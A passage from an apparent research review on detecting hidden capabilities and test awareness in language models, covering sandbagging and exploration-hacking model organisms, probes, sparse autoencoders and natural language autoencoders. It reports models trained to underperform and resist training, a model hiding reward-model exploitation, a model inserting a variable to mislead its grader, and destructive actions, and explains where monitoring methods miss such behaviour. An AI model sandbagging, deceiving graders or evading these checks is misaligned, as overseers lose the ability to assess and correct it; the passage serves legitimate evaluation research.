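Locked models may also be easier to unlock than systems that hide their abilities for other reasons. Their underperformance can follow a simple rule, and their training has made the strong behaviour unusually prominent, so a small intervention may be enough to restore it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on tiny models, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

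Cedar and Oak were also unrealistic because their training gave them a fixed habit of underperforming, so they never had to work out when or how to do it. A system that had to reason about this might reveal its underperformance in its chain of thought. It might also notice the attempt to bring out its capabilities and adapt, for example by performing well on tasks that look like training and continuing to underperform on others.

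The game involved ten models, counting the practice round, and a single blue team, which is far too few to estimate error rates. The most encouraging result was that training on the right task unlocked both of the final game's sandbaggers, but even that is compatible with a wide range of success rates. A method that worked only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty. If an assessor in the running example took 22% as the sensitivity, with the usual false-positive rate of 10%, a clean result would lower the probability of the dangerous capability from 20% to only 18%. Both sandbaggers also came from the same original model, so the two successes are less independent than this calculation assumes.

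### Models that resist training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to resist having their abilities brought out by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so a model that consistently avoids its best answers gives it nothing to reward. They trained models to underperform in this way on biology and AI research tasks, and some of them kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while performing normally on other tasks. An assessor who relied on reinforcement learning alone would have concluded that these models lacked the ability.

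Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the hidden performance, but Jang and colleagues treat this as a sanity check because full correct examples may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Another language model, used as a monitor, could also tell the resisting models from weak ones, even when it saw only their final answers.

Leading commercial models rarely resisted in this way when the researchers told them only that they were in training. When the researchers told them more about the training and gave them a reason to avoid it, some reasoned about holding back and scored lower. All the models that the researchers trained to resist had 14 billion weights and came from one family, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

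In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) question how much can be concluded from the earlier successes. They argue that if a little prompting or training can bring out a test model's hidden capabilities, success on that model is weak evidence that the same method would work on a more capable system. They built a model that withholds some of the security flaws it finds in computer code. It resisted prompting and modest amounts of further training better than earlier test models did, but more training overcame its resistance. The model still named the flaws in its chain of thought, so an assessor who could read that text would have caught the omission.

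Their experiments also show that elicitation can damage the ability it is meant to measure. Some of the training used answers from a weaker model, and the same training cut the score of the original model, which was hiding nothing, by more than half on the harder flaws. A low score after this kind of training could therefore be caused by the training itself. To check, an assessor could give the same training to a comparable model known to have the ability and see whether its score falls.

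## Reading single properties and features from internal activity

An assessor with white-box access can read a model's activations while it processes an input, without changing the model as further training would. A *probe* checks the activations for one property chosen in advance, such as whether the model represents the input as a test. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks the activations down into thousands of features, which the assessor can look through without choosing a property first.

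### How a linear probe works

The researcher starts with two sets of inputs that differ in the property, for example prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce a real user. The model processes them all, and the researcher records its activations at one layer. Each input gives a list of numbers $h$, from which the probe calculates a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ should make the score high for the first set and low for the second. A simple choice for $w$ is the average activation of the first set minus that of the second.

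Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on ordinary ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), and $b = -4$ makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new input with activations (2.8, 5) scores $2 \times 2.8 - 4 = 1.6$, so it resembles the test prompts. The 5 has no effect because the second activation had the same average in both sets.

The researcher needs a threshold to turn the probe's scores into yes-or-no judgments. One way to set it is to run the probe on ordinary conversations that lack the property and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. The false-positive rate is then 1% for conversations of that kind, but it may be quite different for computer code or another language.

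Counting borderline cases can change a rate substantially. Anthropic's 6.5% rate of unverbalized test awareness in Mythos Preview excludes another 9.4% of turns that the summary *Evaluation Awareness* lists as ambiguous, and including them would more than double the rate.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

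### What a probe has learned

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They built a probe at every layer from each of six training sets, 480 probes in all, and kept the one from the best layer for each set. On a public collection of test and deployment prompts, these six probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829.

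The main experiments used a probe trained on questions about whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. It scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.517 for a random direction. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no", without the questions, scored 0.682. This second probe therefore achieved more than half of the main probe's advantage over guessing without any training on the idea of a test.

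Nguyen and colleagues then applied the main probe to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the four sets as tests. These percentages depend on a threshold that the researchers chose on the public collection and reused unchanged. Most of the deception prompts scored clearly differently from the ordinary instructions that the researchers included for comparison. But the probe also flagged some real users' maths questions as tests, which suggests that it was partly responding to the format.

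Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether probes for evaluation awareness only detect a prompt's format. Using a smaller Llama model, she trained a probe on benchmark questions and casual user messages, then had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, but none of the conversational lines taken from a reasoning test.

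Training a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%, and the probe classified every conversational test line correctly. The perfect score is a little suspicious because each line was only the opening of a dialogue, which gives little sign of a test. The probe may have learned the style of that dataset instead.

The wording of the prompts used to build a probe for test awareness can change its results, even if the tasks are identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six announcements of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use, built a probe from each of the 36 pairs, and applied the probes to four models of different sizes from one family. With one pair, test awareness appeared to increase with model size (a correlation of +0.94). When Noël changed only the description of ordinary use,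 the correlation became −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

Noël used the same public collection as Nguyen and colleagues and found that surface form alone separates much of it. Models may still represent being tested, but an assessor can't conclude from one probe that a new model is more aware of tests than its predecessor. The comparison needs many wordings, and adding more test questions won't make up for using only one wording.

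### Probes on newer models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights, including Qwen3, Olmo3 and Gemma4 models. In every model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. But on a set of honesty tests, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the probe scores barely predicted which replies did. The correlation stayed below 0.19 and was mostly no better than that of a random direction.

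These results could mean that the models recognised many tests without saying so, or that the probes measured something else. To tell which, researchers would need to know which prompts a model had recognised as tests.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign is an approximate indicator of that belief. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of replies, but in 94% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset tested.

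The researchers then built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. It reached 0.79 on real conversations and 0.85 on a set of reasoning problems, but was close to chance on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. The 0.85 is unimpressive because the first word of each reasoning prompt predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Two methods that relate activations to words scored 0.72 and 0.63 overall.

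The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly with quiz-like formats, and rarely on the harmful requests that the original model sometimes recognised as tests of its safety. Training may also have changed how the model represents evaluations, which would make probes from the original model work less well. So the low scores may be partly due to the experiment rather than the probes. Still, an assessor of a commercial model usually has no such label, so they couldn't tell that a probe was failing in this way.

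Dangerous capabilities are even harder to probe for. A probe is trained on one model's activations for contrasting inputs, but a capability is a difference between models. If an assessor trains a probe on activations from text about computer attacks and text about gardening, it would detect the topic. To isolate the ability to carry out an attack, the assessor would need activations from the same model with and without that ability, which an ordinary model can't supply. This is partly why the blue team in the sandbagging game probed for deception rather than the hidden ability.

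### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of the property. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations on ordinary text, then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon(h)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features at any moment. The error term $\varepsilon(h)$ is whatever the sum leaves out. Training tries to keep this error small while using few features, typically by minimising

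$$\|\varepsilon(h)\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter, more readable list and usually a larger error.

The features start without labels. To label one, researchers give a language model passages in which the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, and ask what the passages where it is active have in common. They check the label by having the language model use it to predict how active the feature will be in new passages.

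In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that averaging these label scores can mislead. Most features in a dictionary might each respond to one specific pair of tokens and be easy to describe, while a few incomprehensible features might be active everywhere and account for nearly all of the dictionary's output. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

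Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to examine Mythos Preview. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE read one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and the labels on its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". An assessor can search transcripts for moments when such features are active.

### When no dangerous feature turns up

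If the search finds nothing, the dictionary may lack the feature. Training favours directions that reduce the error across a lot of text, and a direction for a concept that appears once in ten million tokens would reduce it very little. The SAE might then approximate the concept with features for similar concepts, or leave it in the error term. The feature may also exist but have a harmless label such as "chemistry terms", lie in a layer that nobody examined, or stay inactive on every test input.

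These gaps compound. Suppose the dictionary has a 50% chance of containing the relevant feature, the label has a 60% chance of making it recognisable, and the test inputs have a 50% chance of activating it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a sensitivity of only 15%. In the running example, with its false-positive rate of 10%, a clean result would lower the probability of the dangerous capability from 20% to 19%.

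Nobody can measure the first of these chances in a real model, because nobody has a complete list of its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore created artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This shows how incomplete a working dictionary can be, but the 9% isn't an estimate for commercial models, because real activations may be easier or harder to break down.

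An SAE with a small average error can still discard information that an assessor needs. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, once on the original activations and once on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Some of what the SAE discarded was needed to recognise harmful requests in a new form, which is what an assessor would most want to do. The assessor can keep the error term and run probes on it too.

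### Google DeepMind's results and change of strategy

Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do well at this task. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between its training sets. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to do this and would work better on new kinds of prompts.

They trained both kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The harmful prompts included requests disguised with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. The final test used different datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

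The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of more than 0.999. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAE did help reveal an accidental difference between the two training sets. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the ordinary probe's excellent score partly depended on the SAE.

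Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAE probes did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have missed the concepts that make it up. The first would be a problem with the whole approach, but better training might fix the second.

Other researchers found much the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report that simple methods matched SAEs even at finding accidental patterns in data. A post about that work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, reports that promising early results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong method to compare SAEs with.

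By December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress towards this goal had been disappointing, and that the approximation error of methods such as sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, without learning what a given improvement made possible. It now wants to judge methods by their results on specific tasks, and to try the simplest method that might work first.

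Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of an existing set of tests, but in about 8% when researchers steered it away from recognising that it was being tested. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't improve on it.

Google DeepMind still regards SAEs as powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. An assessor might therefore reasonably use probes for known concerns and SAEs to look for others. But the evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool consists of things they have found, so it gives little indication of how much they miss.

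### From a reading to a claim about ability

Suppose a feature labelled "security bypass" becomes active while a model reads the configuration of a company's network. An assessor might conclude that the activations contain information about getting past the network's security, that the model uses this information in its answer, that it can carry out a whole break-in, or that it would do so given the chance. The feature's activity directly supports only the first of these claims. Even that support depends on the label being accurate, since the same feature might also become active when the model reads a news story about a burglary.

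A probe or feature can show that information is present in the activations, but not that later parts of the model use it. Testing that requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes. When Heidari and colleagues steered three models towards evaluation, the largest rise in the average score for mentioning a test was between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a three-point scale, depending on the model. Strong steering can also break a model, as a fourth gave irregular results and sometimes empty replies.

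Donnelly and colleagues' results show how far reading and intervening can come apart. They used one direction both to predict the section sign and to steer the model:

| Dataset | AUROC as a probe | Sign rate, steered towards deployment | Sign rate, unsteered | Sign rate, steered towards evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.48 | 0.9% | 14.8% | 37.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.93 | 37.9% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
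| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 0.2% | 11.7% | 56.4% |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 45.7% |

On three of the four datasets, the direction was useless for predicting the sign, but steering along it had a large effect on how often the sign appeared. Steering shows that a push along a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model's own variation along that direction normally does. Better evidence would come from removing the information on inputs where it occurs naturally, and checking that an equally large change in an unrelated direction has less effect.

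The result of suppressing a property may still have more than one explanation. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. Anthropic's discussion, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But suspicion may also help it recognise misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real criminal.

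Neither kind of evidence shows whether a model can carry out a whole task. Breaking into a network might take a hundred actions with tools, each depending on what the previous one returned. An activation recorded at the third action can't contain an error message that the network will send at the fortieth, or show whether the model would recover from it. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time gets all hundred right in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%. No current method of reading activations could tell these two models apart. Google DeepMind says that most existing interpretability methods struggle with behaviours such as long reasoning and tool use.

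Readings taken throughout a long attempt could help explain why it succeeded or failed. But the assessor would have to let the model make the attempt, and the outcome would be much better evidence of the capability than the readings.

The claim that a model *would* do something needs evidence from many situations, because the choice may depend on the instructions, the stakes or the chance of discovery. What a model represents when it chooses can also mislead an assessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that internal readings indicate it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. In these cases, an assessor would have been wrong to treat an active feature that represents wrongdoing as a sign of restraint.

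In a capability assessment, internal readings are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a model fails a hacking exercise while features for the correct vulnerability are active, the assessor has a good reason to repeat the exercise with better tools or further training. Inactive features are only a weak reason to stop testing.

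## Turning internal activity into readable text

An assessor who uses a probe has to choose a property in advance, and one who uses a sparse autoencoder has to rely on a short label for each feature. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which turns the activation at a single token into a few lines of text describing it. The assessor can use it without choosing a question first, but has to work out which parts of the description are true.

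### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with three copies of the model being studied. One copy, the *target*, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the *verbalizer*, learns to turn an activation into text. The third, the *reconstructor*, learns to turn that text back into an activation.

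The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector and leaves a gap where a word would normally go. The researchers put the activation $h$ into the gap, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor sees only this text and produces its own version of the activation, $\hat{h}$. The squared error is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = \sum_i (h_i - \hat{h}_i)^2$$

Training adjusts both models to reduce this error. It changes the reconstructor's weights so that the reconstructor's output moves closer to the original activation. It uses reinforcement learning on the verbalizer, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error.

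The reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to make sense. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. This makes the descriptions readable, but the training starts from one model's guesses about what another is thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

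In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice of words.

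### What the explained variance measures

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns $\bar{h}$. If that error is 10 and the NLA's is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

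The remaining 0.2 to 0.4 is variation the reconstructions did not reproduce. The description may have left something out, or the reconstructor may have converted an accurate description badly. The lost variation may be unimportant to the model's behaviour, or it may include a fact the assessor needs. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the assessor has read 70% of the model's thoughts, or that 70% of the sentences are true.

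*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. In the paper's example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the reconstruction score.

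Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a link between truth and reconstruction. When they deleted single claims about the input text, the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones. But it also rose more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones, and both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that a claim helps reconstruction by being close to the subject rather than by being right. This is a sound objection to treating the FVE as a measure of truth, but only other tests can establish how often the descriptions are wrong.

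### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* also turns activations into words, but it does so to answer a question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activations. An oracle is convenient for an assessor with one specific concern, who might otherwise have to read hundreds of general descriptions to find one that mentions it.

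The drawback of questioning an oracle about a model's internal activity is that the question can suggest the answer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had decided that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. With an oracle, they would have had to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and a "yes" might have been only a plausible guess.

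Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. For example, one explained a reply about getting past electronic locks with an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

The LessWrong post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports similar problems. An oracle predicting which of two answers a model was about to give had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The oracle also answered more readily when it received no activations, so a fluent answer is little evidence that its content reflects the activations. It had some success guessing neighbouring words in a model's reasoning, where it beat a language model that was given the same tokens.

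### Which claims to believe

NLA descriptions contain a substantial number of false claims, and this didn't improve much during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors are usually related to the subject. The descriptions are most reliable about a text's theme, less reliable about names, and least reliable when they claim to quote the text.

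A claim is also more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer describes them all.

These findings come from claims about the input text, which an assessor can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro after being told not to, and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its code. NLA descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. That is a plausible reading of the code, but a verbalizer is a full language model and might have guessed it.

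Sometimes another method can check what an NLA description suggests. In a different test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that. A separate analysis of how features in the model influenced one another supported this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs in this way, to suggest explanations that other methods can test. Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no other method for testing explanations that involve hidden goals and strategic deception in a real model.

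Developers can train an NLA to make fewer false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a grading model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The grading model couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them, and the training gives little reason to trust those claims more.

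### Looking for unspoken awareness of a test

Nobody can directly check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether NLA readings of Opus 4.6 changed when this awareness should have changed. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if an automated grader found a reference to a test in any of its descriptions. The grader agreed with two researchers' hand grading on 97% of a set of 186 descriptions.

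Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were flagged for awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This gives an approximate background rate of 4%. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

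With only 50 coding transcripts, the true background rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Rates of 16% and 26% are therefore more clearly above background than a rate just above 5% would be.

The researchers then changed the model's awareness by steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested, which raised the NLA readings on all six evaluations they tried. Steering it away lowered them. In another check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

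Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA tracks some difference between tests and real use, but not that this difference must be a belief about being tested. An activation that encodes artificial wording or the layout of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. Devbunova's probes mostly detected layout, which makes this a serious possibility. This ambiguity matters less to an assessor who only wants to know which tests look artificial to the model than to one who wants to know why the model behaved well.

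### What fifty tokens can miss

The NLA did badly when Opus 4.6 took a version of the blackmail test, finding less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written in its responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. The responses ran to thousands of tokens and only a small part of them mentioned a test, so few of the 50 sampled tokens came from that part.

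In an invented case, 20 of a transcript's 4,000 tokens carry the sign that an assessor is looking for. The chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{4000}\right)^{50} \approx 22\%$$

If this were a sign of the dangerous capability in the running example, and the scan had the usual 10% false-positive rate, a clean result would lower the probability only from 20% to 18%. That assumes the NLA describes the sign correctly whenever it reads one of the 20 tokens.

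Reading more tokens improves the odds but creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each description of an innocent token has a 0.1% chance of triggering the grader, and these errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Tokens read | Chance of hitting the sign | Chance of flagging an innocent transcript | Text to grade, at 500 tokens per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 5% | 25,000 tokens |
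| 200 | 64% | 18% | 100,000 tokens |
| 500 | 93% | 39% | 250,000 tokens |

The assessor could require two suspicious descriptions instead of one, but would then miss more of the brief signs. Because of the cost, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

One way to cover a transcript with less compute is to average the activations over each stretch of text and describe the average. With 64 tokens to a stretch, 63 descriptions would cover all 4,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging makes some signs easier to detect and others harder. When the small model Qwen3-8B invented a fact because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, so averaging made them easier to detect as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. A secret word that researchers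 had trained a model to hide appeared mostly at the start of its reply, and averaging obscured it.

Sampling doesn't fully explain the failure on the blackmail test, because the NLA descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to the places where the model wrote that it might be in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave this for future work. They also say their measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule of flagging a transcript for one token in 50 is also arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

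### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught this version of Claude to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it did so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

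An automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. With NLAs and no access to the model's training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented study. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the study. An assessor of a real model would have the same advantage if the developer let them copy the weights and train the copies.

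The choice of layer had a large effect. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth used for the researchers' three main NLAs, produced text that mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models. An assessor without that earlier work might well have chosen the later layer and missed the main finding.

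In six models trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing also found that their standard NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained to read. They then built an NLA that receives activations from 28 layers at once, and it recovered more of these words. This removes some of the guesswork about which layer to read, at least for information that the NLA has learned to report.

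The success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one correct report 72% to 80% of the time, but the assessor would still have to tell correct reports from incorrect ones. That would require knowing how often the auditor produces an equally convincing report about a model with nothing hidden.

### Tests on other models

Bazzani and Mossing's work is only a partly independent replication, since Mossing also worked on the original NLA study and both did this research through Anthropic. They looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but doesn't report well, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain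 information ordinary questioning would miss. But Claude Opus 4.8 read the essays and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either method, so an assessor with a stronger model may gain less from an NLA.

Bazzani and Mossing also used an NLA to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training and better designs didn't improve its performance on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite another study in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

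Longer training made some results worse. After the first hundred rounds, the NLAs became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem, although their reconstructions continued to improve. An assessor therefore can't assume that the version with the highest FVE is the most useful. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested publicly available NLAs on problems that a model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They concluded that the descriptions might reveal the hidden reasoning, but "definitely not reliably".

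*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA made for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. This makes the method more practical for repeated assessments, since training an NLA for every new version would be expensive. But if fine-tuning added a concept that takes up a tiny share of the activations, the NLA could omit it entirely and the FVE would hardly fall.

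### Content that may never become words

A description in words might be a poor way to capture parts of a model's processing that don't resemble words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the part of a model's activity that it can most readily put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activation affects the final layer, at the same token $t$ or any later token $t'$, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

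$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The *Jacobian lens* combines $J_\ell$ with the model's own method of scoring tokens to give a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to say the token at some point. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

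Some tasks depend heavily on this small part. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Its activations contain the direction for "spider", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". When they removed the most active word directions, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage.

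The same lens can also reveal intentions that a model doesn't express. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. Even on ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies. It showed no such words for an unmodified model.

But a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, or something else that depended on the length. An assessor looking for hidden knowledge might therefore learn more from the lens by asking the model about the subject while reading its activations.

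The lens may miss underperformance that comes from habit. The sandbagging models Cedar and Oak had learned a fixed response to the absence of a password, and such a response might work without activating a word such as "hide". The lens would then show no sign that the model was hiding an ability. The lens also produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

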